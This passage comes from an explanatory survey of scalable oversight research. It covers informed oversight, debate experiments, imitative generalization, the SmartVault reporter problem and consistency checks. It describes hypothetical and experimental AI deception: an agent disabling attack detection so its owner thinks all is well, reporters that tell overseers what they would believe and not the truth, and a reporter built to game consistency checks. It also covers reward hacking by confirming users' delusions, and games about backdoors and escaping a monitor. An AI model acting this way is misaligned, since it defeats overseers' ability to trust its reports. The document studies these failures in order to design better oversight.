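ARC's researchers guessed that the strategy of widening human understanding would fail even with unlimited computation, at least without a great deal more effort, although the counterexamples would be stranger. They also said they would regard a solution as major progress if its only drawback was needing a very large amount of computation. The particular argument about gradient descent and science therefore depends on the computation budget, but whether people could in principle come to understand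 everything a model knows remains an open question.

Even on a tight budget, each judgment can be expensive if the overseer makes few of them. For reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its actions, Christiano gives a rule of thumb that an overseer ten times as expensive as the model is affordable if it judges fewer than a tenth of the model's actions. If it judges one action in a hundred, it adds 10 per cent to the cost of running the model. The obstacle is the cost of acquiring the knowledge needed for the judgments, which doesn't fall when the overseer judges fewer actions.

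### An overseer who knows what the model knows

Christiano had earlier stated the underlying requirement as the problem of *informed oversight*, which is to work out everything that a model knows about how good its proposed action is. Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an entry on a reference site that covered AI alignment, puts the problem formally. An overseer B judges an agent A. The agent produces an output *y* and receives the reward B(*y*), while U(*y*) is what the output is really worth to the overseer. Rewarding the agent works if B(*y*) is an *efficient* estimate of U(*y*) relative to A, which roughly means that A cannot predict in which direction the estimate will be wrong. In symbols, with 𝔼_A for what A expects,

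𝔼_A[B(y)] = 𝔼_A[U(y)] for every output y

Suppose the agent can produce an output worth 4 or one worth 7. If the overseer's estimates are noisy but the agent can't predict the noise, it expects rewards of 4 and 7 and produces the better output. If it can predict that the overseer will overrate the worse output by 5, it expects rewards of 9 and 7 and produces the worse one. The overseer's average accuracy matters less than whether the agent can predict its errors. Arbital adds that it is difficult to keep the errors unpredictable to the agent, even when the overseer is smarter.

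Christiano gives the example of an agent that protects a computer system. Its owner rewards it when there seems to have been no attack, so the agent searches for actions that will lead the owner to conclude that all is well, such as disabling the means of detecting attacks. The owner may see every bit that crosses the network and still learn almost nothing about what the traffic does.

Christiano argues that if an overseer rejects every action it doesn't understand, its agent will lose to agents without that restriction, because some actions work for reasons that are hard to discover. Amplification might eventually reveal why such an action works, but by then a more capable agent will have found new actions that are even harder to explain. Asking the agent to explain its actions may not be enough, because the overseer sometimes needs a hint about why an action is *bad*, which the agent has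 no reason to give. Some of what the agent knows also comes from complicated patterns in its training data that no short hint can convey. The overseer could look at the same data, but nobody has shown that it would learn everything the agent learned from it.

The overseer only has to know which facts the model knows, which Christiano considers a narrower task than understanding all of the model's workings. He tries to make this requirement precise with *ascription universality*, which compares the overseer with an arbitrary computation C.

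The definition first needs a way to assign beliefs to the overseer and to C. One can ask the overseer questions and take its answers as its beliefs. For C, Christiano allows any reasonable method. For example, if C outputs 1 for the number 113327 and would have output 0 if that number had not been prime, one can say C believes that 113327 is prime, even though C never states this in words.

The comparison depends on someone's point of view. Call that person's expectations 𝔼, the overseer's 𝔼₁ and the computation's 𝔼₂. The overseer *dominates* the computation, from that point of view, if for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs,

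𝔼[X | Φ] = 𝔼[𝔼₁(X) | Φ]

An overseer dominates a computation C if the person trusts the overseer's estimate whatever they learn about C's. Suppose the person hears that the overseer puts the chance that the diamond is in the vault at 20 per cent, and that C, on some way of reading its beliefs, puts it at 90 per cent. They should still put the chance at about 20 per cent, because they believe the overseer has already taken into account whatever C based its estimate on. An overseer is universal if it dominates every computation.

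No fixed overseer can manage this, since there is always a more sophisticated computation. Christiano therefore lets the overseer grow with C, and mainly wants it to be only slightly more powerful than C, so his goal already includes competitiveness. The overseer may also use C as a hint. In one version, two debaters are trained alongside the model, can read its parameters and internal activity, and can refer to individual training examples.

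If such an overseer existed, basing the reward on the overseer's estimates would give us a simple argument for trusting the agent. If the agent picks action *a*₁ over *a*₂ because the reward for *a*₁ is higher, then the overseer believes that *a*₁ is really better. We trust the overseer over both the agent and ourselves, so we should believe it too. Whether translating is easier than simulating the overseer matters when the overseer knows less than the predictor. It would matter much less here, because a faithful simulation of an overseer who knows everything the predictor knows would give the same answers as the translator.

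Christiano's analysis suggests where that is likely to happen. Some computations reason from a few axioms that fit the data, and an overseer can follow the deductions and come to trust the axioms because they fit. Other computations are harder, such as a program that simulates a room atom by atom and may contain a great deal of information about two people in it, Alice and Bob. To extract that information, the overseer has to search for a "bridging" hypothesis that connects atoms to people. Christiano hopes that this search is not much harder than the search that found the physics, but calls the discussion speculative. He worries most about opaque computations that work but have no clean argument for why. He thought that none of his practical versions of the overseer was plausibly universal without some additional mechanism.

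The definition also implies only that we don't *expect* a computation to trick the overseer. A computation might still succeed by luck, through an assumption that the overseer reasonably thought silly, and training searches over so many computations that it could select a lucky one. Christiano responds by applying the requirement to the whole process, including the selection, which again makes the overseer's task larger.

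### How much assistance helps judges

Experiments on AI assistance test a more modest claim, that weaker judges make better decisions with help. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) had people work on difficult tasks while chatting with an unreliable language model. The people did substantially better than both the model alone and their own performance without help. Bowman and colleagues call this method a trivial baseline. The result shows that a person can sometimes use an assistant's help and discard at least some of its mistakes, even when no procedure rewards the assistant for honesty.

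Researchers have since tested more structured kinds of help. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues proposed that models write critiques to help people evaluate answers. In 2024, two groups, led by Khan and by Kenton, studied debates between language models. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) reports that both groups found that interacting with a stronger agent can improve a judge's accuracy. It also notes that earlier work tested only a few models and did not compare judges of different strength. Without that comparison, it is hard to say whether such help will remain effective as the overseen models improve.

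Engels and colleagues study this with games in which one model oversees another. Every model plays both roles and gets a separate Elo rating for each, on the scale that chess players use. If the overseer's rating is E_G and its opponent's is E_H, the overseer's chance of winning is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

An overseer with the same rating as its opponent wins 50 per cent of games, and one rated 400 points lower wins about 9 per cent. Engels and colleagues then ask how each role's rating depends on the model's general ability, which they measure by its score on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots. They expect the rating in each role to be flat until the model is capable enough to play at all, then rise in a straight line, and level off once further ability no longer helps.

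In the debate game, two models take opposing sides of a question and argue for three rounds. A third model reads the transcript and picks a winner. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters gained no advantage. Engels and colleagues expected this result for the debaters, who argue against each other. They found similar patterns on two other sets of questions, but on a fourth, BoolQ, more capable judges did hardly any better.

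In the three other games, the overseer faces an opponent who hides something. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a single hidden enemy. In Backdoor Code, an auditor inspects programs for hidden malicious behaviour. Wargames is a role-played story in which a monitor tries to keep an AI from escaping, and a third model narrates the events and decides who won.

Engels and colleagues use their fitted lines to estimate how well *nested* oversight would work, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step. Amplification and recursive reward modeling build up their assistants in a similar way. The last column gives the estimated chance that every step succeeds when the strongest model is 400 points of general ability above the first overseer, with the number of steps chosen to maximize that chance.

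| Game | Which role gains more from general ability | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | The judge | 51.7% |
| Mafia | The villagers | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | The author of the backdoor | 10.0% |
| Wargames | The monitor | 9.4% |

Although the figure for debate is much higher than the others, it is only 1.7 points better than guessing, because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. In the other games, random play almost never wins, so even 10 per cent reflects some skill.

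The number of steps involves a trade-off, which one of the paper's examples illustrates. Suppose each point of general ability adds one point to the rating in both roles, the strongest model is 500 points above the first overseer in general ability, and its rating as an opponent is 300 points above that overseer's rating. With *n* equal steps, the opponent's lead at each step is 500/*n* − 200 points. The chance of overall success is the chance of winning one step, multiplied by itself *n* times:

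| Steps | Opponent's lead at each step | Chance of winning one step | Chance of winning all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 15.1% | 15.1% |
| 2 | 50 | 42.9% | 18.4% |
| 3 | −33 | 54.8% | 16.4% |
| 4 | −75 | 60.6% | 13.5% |

More steps make each one easier, but add chances to fail. Two steps are best here, but they improve the odds only slightly. Nesting helps because the overseer has a 200-point advantage in this game when the two models are equally capable. If the opponent had the advantage at equal ability, the analysis suggests that a single step would be best.

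The estimates depend on strong assumptions. Engels and colleagues assume that the fitted lines continue without levelling off, and that success at one step doesn't depend on what happened at another. They induce deception by prompting the models, and their judges are all models, so the results don't measure how much assistance helps people. The backdoors were often obvious enough for a person to spot. More capable models succeeded more often in the backdoor game because their programs worked more often, but their working backdoors were no more likely to get past the auditor than those of weaker models. This is mildly encouraging, but the backdoors were much simpler than those a real attacker would use.

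*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) also looks for ways to rely less on the judge. It combines statistical calibration with methods that make an agent act cautiously, aiming for formal guarantees that hold while the agent is in use. It presents this approach as a complement to debate and similar methods.

### Accuracy and the cost of simulating the judge

A judge's error rate sets an upper limit on *e*, the share of training questions in the break-even condition on which the overseer is confidently and predictably wrong. A judge who is wrong on 10 per cent of questions might have an *e* of 10 per cent if every error follows from some persuasive type of argument, or close to zero if the errors are too scattered for any model to predict. Lowering the error rate helps the direct translator in the first case but makes little difference in the second.

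Two judges with the same accuracy can differ greatly in C_S, the amount of work needed to simulate the judge. In the debate game, a simulator that replayed the whole procedure would have to produce six speeches and a verdict, which is a lot of work compared with reading off a fact that the predictor has already inferred. But a model that has seen enough verdicts may learn to guess them from the question and the two answers alone, which would not make the judge any less accurate.

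Better accuracy can make a judge easier to predict. If a judge is right 95 per cent of the time, a model that knows the answers can predict the judge's verdicts 95 per cent of the time by telling the truth, which is harmless. The strategy depends on whether predicting the other 5 per cent takes more computation than the translator uses. To test this, researchers would have to train models of different sizes to predict an assisted judge's mistakes without seeing the transcript, then check whether more assistance makes the mistakes harder to predict. Engels and colleagues measured only who won the games and did not train any model on the judges' verdicts. They suggest trying their framework next on training from human feedback.

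The experiments are also limited by the kind of knowledge they involve. As in the earlier experiments they followed, the researchers create a knowledge gap by giving the debaters an article that contains the answer and withholding it from the judge. A debater can quote the article, and the judge can understand the quotation. ARC's counterexample concerns knowledge that would take more computation to explain than it took to acquire, and the article contains no such knowledge.

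## Overseers who adopt a world model found by machine learning

The breaker's last reply relied on the claim that gradient descent may acquire knowledge with less computation than it takes to explain that knowledge to people. *Imitative generalization* tries to avoid the need for that explanation. A learning algorithm searches directly for a body of knowledge that would make people good at predicting the data, and people then take that knowledge as given and use it to answer questions. Beth Barnes's *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* (2021) sets out a simplified version of the method, which Christiano had proposed under the name "learning the prior". Barnes describes it as more of a research proposal than an algorithm.

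### The objective

Imitative generalization starts with two sets of questions, D and D′. The answers to the questions in D are known, but D is too large for anyone to study. Nobody knows the answers to the questions in D′, which may also differ systematically from D. D might contain forecasting questions from past years, and D′ questions about future years. If developers train a network on D and run it on D′, the network's biases determine how it extends what it learned, whereas in imitative generalization people decide this.

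The search looks for the candidate body of knowledge *z* with the highest score:

z* = the z that maximises M_prior(z) + Σ M_L(y | x, z), summed over all pairs (x, y) in D

Here *x* is a question in D and *y* its known answer. M_prior(z) estimates the log probability a person would give *z* before seeing any data. M_L(y | x, z) estimates the log probability a person would give *y* as the answer to *x* if they assumed *z* was true. By Bayes' rule, if the answers are independent given *z*, the probability of *z* after seeing the data is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of each answer given *z*. Taking logarithms turns this product into the sum above. So *z*\* is roughly what a person would believe after studying all of D, although no person considers more than one example at a time.

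M_prior and M_L are models trained on samples of human judgments, because the search has to score too many candidates for people to judge them all. People are bad at stating probabilities directly, so Barnes has them compare two candidates, or two examples, and fits the models to their choices. During the search, developers collect new judgments about the candidates it has reached and retrain both models. Otherwise the search could settle on a *z* that M_prior scores too highly and a person would reject.

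Once the search has found *z*\*, people use it to answer a random sample of the questions in D′. Another model is trained to imitate their answers and then answers the remaining questions. Because the sample is random, this model never has to extrapolate to a new kind of question.

Random sampling only guarantees good answers on average. Suppose the model trains on N human answers and then answers 10N questions, with a 1/(10N) chance of giving a disastrous answer to each question, both in training and afterwards. It has about a 90 per cent chance of giving no disastrous answers in training, and about a 63 per cent chance of giving at least one afterwards. Christiano accepts this limit and leaves rare failures to other methods.

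### Huskies on snow

Barnes gives the example of labelling dog photographs by breed. The labellers know about dogs but can't identify every breed. In D, the labelled set, every husky stands on snow, while in D′ some stand on grass. A network trained on D might learn that a picture with a white lower half shows a husky, because this rule fits D as well as one based on what huskies look like. It would then mislabel the huskies on grass.

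With imitative generalization, *z* is a text that tells people how to label the photographs. One candidate describes a husky as a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf. Another tells the labeller to look for white pixels in the bottom half of the picture. Suppose that D has 100 photographs, and that people give the wolf description a prior probability of 1 in 1,000 and the white-pixel rule 1 in 100,000. Suppose also that a labeller following either one gives the right label a probability of 90 per cent on each photograph. With these invented numbers, the scores in natural logarithms are:

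| Instructions | Prior | Fit to 100 photographs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks like a wolf | −6.9 | −10.5 | −17.4 |
| White lower half | −11.5 | −10.5 | −22.0 |

The wolf description wins, and a labeller who has read it will recognise a husky on grass.

The prior counts only once, while the fit counts again for every photograph. If the white-pixel rule is easier to apply and labellers using it assign 96 per cent probability to the right label, its total rises to −15.6 and it wins. A better candidate might be the wolf description plus a note that whoever collected these photographs found their huskies in winter. If people give this a prior of 1 in 10,000 and it also reaches 96 per cent, its total is higher still, at −13.3. A labeller who has read it knows not to expect huskies to be in snow in someone else's photographs. So the method needs people with sensible priors and a search good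 enough to find candidates like this one.

Barnes admits that nobody needs the method to label dogs, because the labellers could read a guide to the breeds or study D and make their own notes. The method is for cases where no guide exists and people can't work out the pattern from a few examples.

### Predictions that come with an explanation

A simpler scheme would train a model to give a prediction and an explanation, rewarding it for accurate predictions and penalising it for explanations that people find suspicious. The model could base its predictions on the white pixels and write that the dog looks like a wolf. On D, the predictions would be accurate and the explanation plausible, so training would not change either.

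Imitative generalization makes this harder, because a person makes the predictions using *z*. If *z* leaves out information needed to predict accurately, the person predicts badly and *z* scores poorly.

Relying on *z* can also take less computation than relying on debate or amplification alone. A model can give some answers only because it has trained on an enormous dataset. To justify such an answer in a debate, the debaters might have to go through the whole dataset again, possibly at many points in the argument. With imitative generalization, the search goes through the dataset once, and the debaters can then refer to *z*\*. Barnes therefore expected the method to let debate answer questions that would otherwise take a huge amount of computation.

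### Finding a z that people can use

*z* has to be able to hold everything a neural network could learn, in a form people can understand. Writing all of that out could take trillions of words. At 250 words a minute, reading one trillion words without a break would take about 7,600 years.

In Christiano's full version, nobody reads all of *z*. A model represents it by producing any part on request, and debaters argue about what *z* implies for a particular question, quoting only the parts they need. He doubted that this would work if *z* were one continuous text, and preferred a tree in which each item refers to slightly simpler items, down to pieces that a person can read. The developers then have to assume more about the assistants, because people depend on them to find the relevant parts and report them fairly.

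Searching through texts is also difficult, because a text can't be improved by small numerical steps as a network can. Barnes suggests training a model to imitate candidates that people propose, then using the model to guide the search. She thinks a bigger problem is that some knowledge may not fit into words at any reasonable length. Diagrams might help with dog breeds, because people are good at recognizing things by sight, but it is much less clear what would help someone follow instructions about how proteins fold.

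Her alternative is to let *z* be a neural network with notes attached to its parts, such as a note that a certain neuron responds to dogs' ears. A person could then label a photograph by running the network and checking which parts become active, without following the calculations inside each part. The search could start from a network already trained on D and adjust the network and the notes together.

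The notes might be wrong. If a note described the network's snow detector as a husky detector, a labeller who relied on it would do just as well on D. The prior is supposed to catch this, because a person who saw that the "husky" part becomes active without any signal from the parts for ears, tail or fur would judge the note implausible. This only works if people can understand the network well enough to make such judgements, and Barnes does not know what kind of notes would allow that.

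Critics also worry that people can't assign a prior probability to a large *z*. People find it difficult to give a probability to even one scientific claim, and *z* may contain thousands. The claims also affect one another's plausibility, so people can't simply judge each one separately and combine the results. The usual answer is that developers have nothing better than the best judgment of a person with AI assistance, and that if such people came to prefer the network's own biases, they could adopt them. This is a reason to use human judgment, but it doesn't show that people can judge something this large.

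The method must also compete with ordinary training. A search over *z*, with models of human judgment that have to keep up with the search, could easily be harder than fitting one network to D. People using *z*\* would have to predict as well as that network. Someone who identifies dogs from written features may do worse than someone who has seen thousands of them, and an ordinary network is more like the second person. Christiano later wrote that a competitive *z* would probably have to look a lot like a neural network's weights. He acknowledged that the method might then in some sense only reframe the original problem.

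### What the SmartVault's operator would learn

Christiano and colleagues assumed that these difficulties could be overcome and asked whether the method would then solve the SmartVault problem. In their version, each candidate *z* is a change to the human Bayes net. A model learns to estimate how well people with AI assistants would predict the rest of a video after a given change to their net. A search that may use as much computation as training the predictor would have taken finds the change that leads to the best predictions. An operator then adopts the new net, runs the vault with it and labels the footage.

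This defeats the reporter from the previous round, which did its best inference in the best model that people could learn through AI-assisted science within the budget. Suppose the predictor has learned that a certain pattern of electrical activity corrupts the camera's memory, and explaining this to people would exceed the budget. The search can add this regularity to the operator's net simply because it improves the predictions. The operator then uses it to freeze the camera's picture, removes the diamond and labels the clip correctly. The reporter's net lacks the regularity, so the reporter answers that the diamond is still there, and training penalises that answer.

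Christiano and colleagues mention that a special form of debate might achieve something similar. The debaters would propose whole models of the world, and the developers would test each one against the training data. A single move could be about as large as the debaters themselves.

### When the best model has no diamond in it

The search selects for good predictions of the footage. The hope is that it will add facts about transistors to the human Bayes net and leave "diamond" and "robber" as they were, but the net that predicts best may have no node for the diamond. A person who adopted that net could predict the footage perfectly and still be unable to answer "Is the diamond still there?" This is an *ontology mismatch*, in which a model's concepts don't match human ones.

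The net might also keep a node called "diamond" but change what it means. Suppose the node now stands for whether the camera will show a diamond. The new meaning works in every ordinary clip and is at least as useful as the old one for predicting footage. But if a robber takes the diamond and tapes a photograph of it over the lens, the operator will see that the node is on and label the diamond safe. Christiano and colleagues think a changed meaning is just as bad as a missing node, and worse if the operator doesn't notice.

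The human prior offers limited protection. People might find a world without diamonds implausible, but the prior counts once, while the predictions count for every clip, as with the huskies. The prior may even work against the developers. A net that includes an account of how its variables make up a diamond contains more claims, so it may seem less plausible than a net without one, and the account doesn't improve the predictions.

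The developers could add questions about diamonds to D, so that a *z* with no account of diamonds would score badly. But people would have to supply the answers, so a *z* that links its variables to what people would conclude from the footage would fit those answers as well as one that links its variables to the diamond's real location. The developers would again be unable to tell a direct translator from an overseer simulator.

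Christiano and colleagues suggest that if a predictor represented the world as atoms where people think of solid objects, ordinary science might well find the new physics with fewer resources than gradient descent, and the right translation would probably be easy to pick out. An AI might instead predict the long-term future from principles about whole societies that don't refer to what any individual believes. Christiano and colleagues worry most about messier mismatches. These may already exist, since researchers who look inside large language models recognise some of the computations but fail to recognise many others. But those models may still use mostly human concepts that nobody has identified in them yet.

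Overseers may find a world model much easier to understand once they have it. Christiano and colleagues compare this to aliens giving humanity the code for a simulation of our universe and a computer to run it on. Discovering the rules might have taken people tens of thousands of years, but they could watch the simulation produce a scene and look for the part of the code that corresponds to a person walking. The right match might then be obvious within a few years. In the Game of Life universe, people given the grid's three rules would find no mention of a "D", but they could run the rules and look for a five-cell pattern that drifts diagonally.

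This would help with labelling only if someone could describe how people recognise the right match for any model they might receive. Christiano and colleagues had no such description. They wanted one, even if the procedure it described was too slow to use, because developers might be able to turn it into a training objective for the reporter.

### Making the predictor think in human concepts

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed the opposite approach, in which people keep their own concepts and the predictor has to do part of its thinking in them. Turner assumes that the developers have a perfect simulation of a person's Bayes net. The predictor starts on its forecast, and an encoder then translates its internal state into the simulated person's beliefs. The simulated person reasons from those beliefs, and a decoder passes the result back to the predictor, which finishes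 the forecast. Of 90 steps of computation, the predictor might take the first 30, the simulated person the next 30 and the predictor the last 30. At the end, the encoder translates the predictor's final state into the simulated person's beliefs, and the reporter answers questions from them.

Training for accurate forecasts should then reward faithful translation. If the encoder gave the simulated person only what an observer would believe, the person's 30 steps would add nothing to the forecast. Turner would randomize the moment of the handover to stop the encoder from translating faithfully for forecasting but unfaithfully for reporting. After training, the developers could leave the simulated person out of the forecasting, so the forecasts should lose little accuracy.

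Turner's write-up includes a counterexample from Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher. The encoder could tell the simulated person what a set of imaginary extra cameras would show. This would help the person reason and lead to correct answers in every case that people understand. But a sufficiently clever theft would fool the imaginary cameras too, and the reporter would answer that the diamond is safe even though the predictor has inferred that it is gone.

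In this design too, translation takes more computation as the predictor becomes more sophisticated. Eventually the encoder might do better by working out what an observer would believe, setting the simulated person's answers to match, and using the rest of its computation on the forecast. Turner thought it 90 per cent likely that every simple design of this kind has counterexamples. So the proposal avoids replacing human concepts, but it doesn't guarantee that the encoder connects them correctly to the predictor's.

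### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Whether people can learn a machine's concepts is partly an empirical question. Barnes mentions that the researchers who built OpenAI Microscope, a collection of images showing what the neurons in several vision networks respond to, learned a lot from it about telling dog breeds apart.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, ran a more careful test with AlphaZero, a system that learned chess by playing against itself and plays better than any person. They represented a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity and searched for directions associated with AlphaZero's choice of one plan over another. They kept only concepts that contained information missing from human games and that another AI could learn from examples. For each concept, they made puzzles from positions in which it mattered.

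Four grandmasters each solved puzzles for three or four concepts without help, studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's calculations, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Puzzles seen in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 36 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 36 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 36 |
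| 4 | 38% | 44% | 48 |

All four players improved, but they were tested on very few puzzles. With four puzzles per concept in each phase, the percentages correspond to 12 puzzles a phase for three of the players and 16 for the fourth. The players therefore gained five, three, two and one correct answers, which raised their combined score from 13 to 24 out of 52. The study had no comparison group that practised without AlphaZero's calculations, and Schut and colleagues note that the puzzles may have varied in difficulty.

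One player learned a concept that combined improving one's own pieces with restricting the opponent's, and went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four. Another concept involved giving up a pawn to gain space. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one of its puzzles before the lesson, but afterwards rejected AlphaZero's move in another because it seemed to let the opponent keep the extra pawn. In the final phase, the players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose a different one. Schut and colleagues suspect that familiar strategies still guided their decisions.

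The last phase resembles the fit term in imitative generalization, since it tests whether a person who has learned a concept can use it to predict new cases. The test was favourable, though, because the pupils were among the best players in the world and the researchers had already filtered out concepts that another AI could not learn. Chess also has no equivalent of a world model that lacks the concept of a diamond, because the grandmasters and AlphaZero share the same board, pieces and legal moves. The players could therefore check each suggestion in terms they already understood.

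The players also learned from worked examples, without written descriptions of AlphaZero's concepts. This fits Barnes's worry that written instructions may be a poor way to convey what a network has learned. Schut and colleagues searched only for concepts with a simple linear form, so their study does not estimate how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn.

### Learning that stays in writing

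Direct tests of imitative generalization are hard to find. In June 2026, a reader commenting on *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* (Biddulph et al., 2026) knew of no experiments on imitative generalization but saw big similarities between it and prompt optimization. Biddulph and colleagues improved a language model's performance by changing its written instructions and leaving its weights alone. The model attempts a set of tasks, a second model reads the attempts and their rewards and proposes better instructions, and the process keeps the best instructions and repeats.

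The instructions correspond to *z*, and the model that follows them takes the place of the person who predicts with *z*. The search has no human prior, and it uses reward, whereas imitative generalization uses predictive fit. The researchers apply human standards only afterwards, when they delete instructions they don't want.

They tested this in three settings where the reward had a deliberate flaw. In one, the reward favoured agreeing with the delusions of users who had trusted AI advice before and disagreeing with sceptical users. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught a model to do this, but its written reasoning very rarely mentioned sorting users by trust. The optimised instructions described the whole procedure in plain English. Across the settings, most of the instructions that led a model to exploit a flaw frequently also described it. Deleting those passages generally lowered the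 flawed reward and improved performance on what the researchers wanted.

In two of the three settings, however, no set of instructions earned as much reward as reinforcement learning. This is a small instance of the competitiveness problem. Biddulph and colleagues suggest that some strategies may be inherently hard to put into words. They narrowed the gap by supplying the search with examples from a model that had already learned the task through reinforcement learning.

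Readable instructions could also have effects that their wording didn't reveal. The researchers' automatic editor removed the main description of the flaw from one set of instructions, but a leftover line recommending jargon such as "Quantum" and "Surveillance" still tended to make the model confirm users' delusions. Biddulph and colleagues think a careful person would probably notice such a line, and each run produces only one set of instructions to check. A *z* with trillions of words would be much harder to check.

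## Overseers who check answers against one another

The methods described so far try to give the overseer more of the predictor's knowledge. An overseer that learns nothing new about the vault can still become harder to fool by comparing the reporter's answers with one another. The developers run the predictor on many plans and ask the reporter the same questions about each. Suppose two plans and their footage are almost identical, but a viewer could spot the tampering in only one of them. If the reporter describes tampering only in that one, it is probably reporting what a person could see.

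A simulator treats each clip separately and gives whatever answer would convince a person about that clip. To pass a comparison, it would also have to consider its answers about other clips. If the developers choose the clips at random, it can't predict which ones will be compared, and a set of 10,000 clips contains about 167 billion groups of three. The translator doesn't need to prepare for these comparisons, because all its answers come from a single model of the world. Christiano and colleagues therefore hoped that comparisons could make honest answering the strategy that takes the least computation.

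To judge whether answers are consistent, the overseer can use people's rough expectations about how facts go together, such as that an object will probably still be in the same place a moment later. The developers can use the reporter's answers to estimate how often this expectation holds across many clips, have the overseer rate how implausible the result is, and add that rating to the training penalty.

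### A robber and a suspicious correlation

Christiano and colleagues work through one such check. A robber will steal the diamond unless the SmartVault stops them. Across some range of plans, the SmartVault has a 1 per cent chance of stopping the robber and a 1 per cent chance of tampering with the sensors so that nothing seems to have happened, so the diamond appears safe about 2 per cent of the time. These chances are unrealistically high for random plans, but the argument doesn't depend on their size.

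In some of the plans, the SmartVault repeatedly reads one location in the computer's memory. This harmless-looking property, X, can corrupt neighbouring locations and is a first step towards corrupting the camera. The predictor has learned this and gives tampering a 49 per cent chance when X is present. People can notice X but don't know what it does, so they still give tampering a 1 per cent chance. For these plans, the predictor puts the chance that the diamond will look safe at about 50 per cent, while people put it at about 2 per cent.

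The direct translator reports the predictor's beliefs. Tampering happens in 49 per cent of cases and a successful defence in 1 per cent. If the two are independent, both happen in about 0.5 per cent of cases.

The simulator takes only the footage from the predictor. The diamond is visibly gone in half the clips and appears safe in the rest. When it appears safe, the simulator reproduces the reasoning of a person who started out thinking tampering and a successful defence equally likely, so it gives each about a 50 per cent chance. Across all the clips, this makes 25 per cent for each. The person would hardly ever conclude that both had happened, because either one is enough to explain the footage.

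| Given X | Tampering | Diamond safe | Both | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 49% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Overseer simulator | 25% | 25% | 0.25% | 6% |

Christiano and colleagues give 0.5 per cent for the simulator's "both", which seems to leave out the half of the clips in which the diamond is gone. Including them would make it about 0.25 per cent, and either figure is far below 6 per cent. In 400 clips with X, independent events would coincide about 25 times, but the simulator would report about one coincidence. Each of its answers looks reasonable alone, so the overseer has to count them together to see the pattern, but doesn't have to know what the memory accesses do.

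A negative correlation doesn't prove simulation, since the SmartVault might have the resources for only one of the two actions. But when the predictor expects the diamond to look safe more often than people do, the simulator always implies a stronger negative correlation than the translator. When people overestimate how often the diamond will look safe, the simulator's correlation is biased in the opposite direction. To find out which case applies, the developers can tabulate the reporter's answers about four facts (X, tampering, whether the diamond is safe and whether it looks safe). They then penalise a correlation in the direction they would expect from a simulator.

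### How a reporter could pass the check

A reporter could learn to pass without translating. Starting from the simulator's beliefs about a clip, it would look for a property X and two events whose correlation would expose the reporter. It would then adjust its beliefs about those events to remove the correlation, while keeping them compatible with the footage. In the robber's case, it could report both tampering and a successful defence in about one in six of the clips where the diamond looks safe. Among all clips with X, it would then report tampering in 29 per cent, a safe diamond in 29 per cent and both in 8.6 per cent, as expected if the two reports were independent. It would still call the diamond safe 29 times as often as it should.

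This reporter could overcorrect and look more consistent than the translator, because the human Bayes net contains systematic errors and honest answers won't always fit people's expectations. Christiano and colleagues had very little idea whether this would make such checks fail.

Most of the cheating reporter's work depends on the human net, whose size is fixed. One step depends on the predictor, because the reporter has to know whether people over- or underestimate how often the diamond looks safe. It could find out by running the predictor on many clips with X, but this would take a lot of computation. It could use a model of intermediate size instead. If that model's estimate differs from people's, theirs is probably wrong, so the reporter learns which way to adjust without running the full predictor.

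In Christiano and colleagues' illustration, the human net has size N, the intermediate model 2N and the predictor 10¹² × N. If the computation needed to run a model is roughly proportional to its size, a thousand runs of the intermediate model take 2,000N, or two billionths of the computation for one run of the predictor. The check therefore adds to C_S, but the added amount, unlike C_T, doesn't have to grow with the predictor. Christiano and colleagues call this argument far from watertight, and they think it quite possible that some other consistency check would give translation a large advantage in computation.

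### Provers who cannot confer

Complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory problems require, gives some reason to hope for a better check. In an *interactive proof*, a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weak verifier that a statement is true. The verifier asks questions meant to let it accept true statements and, with high probability, reject false ones. A single prover can find its most convincing answers using memory that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size, so it can't prove to a careful verifier any statement that would take more memory than that to check. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable within this limit.

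Two provers who can't communicate are more useful to the verifier than one. The verifier asks each a question without revealing what it asked the other. The provers may agree on a plan beforehand, but the plan has to produce matching answers to every pair of questions the verifier might choose. Even exponential time generally isn't enough to find the most convincing plan. A lie is therefore much harder to sustain, and the verifier can settle a much broader class of problems.

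A reporter that answers questions about separate clips is in a similar position. Using the same network for every question is like agreeing on a plan in advance, but the network has no access to the other clips while it works on one. The theorem helps the overseer less than this similarity suggests, because its verifier asks questions designed to expose any false statement, whereas the SmartVault's overseer only compares answers with everyday expectations. The reporter with the intermediate model passes because a false story can also meet those expectations.

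The best-known theorems about interactive proofs concern exactly specified computations. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that the main ones become false when the computation can consult a black box, such as a person's judgment. They address this by making two provers compete.

### Arguments with flaws that nobody can find

Some theorems about debate still hold when a black box is added. *AI Safety via Debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) showed that a judge with limited time can settle any problem in PSPACE by listening to two debaters with unlimited computing power. Suppose one debater writes down the result of each step in a computation of about a million steps, and the other names a step that is wrong. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that the judge then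 needs to read only 23 bits of the transcript, 20 to identify the step the second debater named and 3 to check that step's output against its two inputs.

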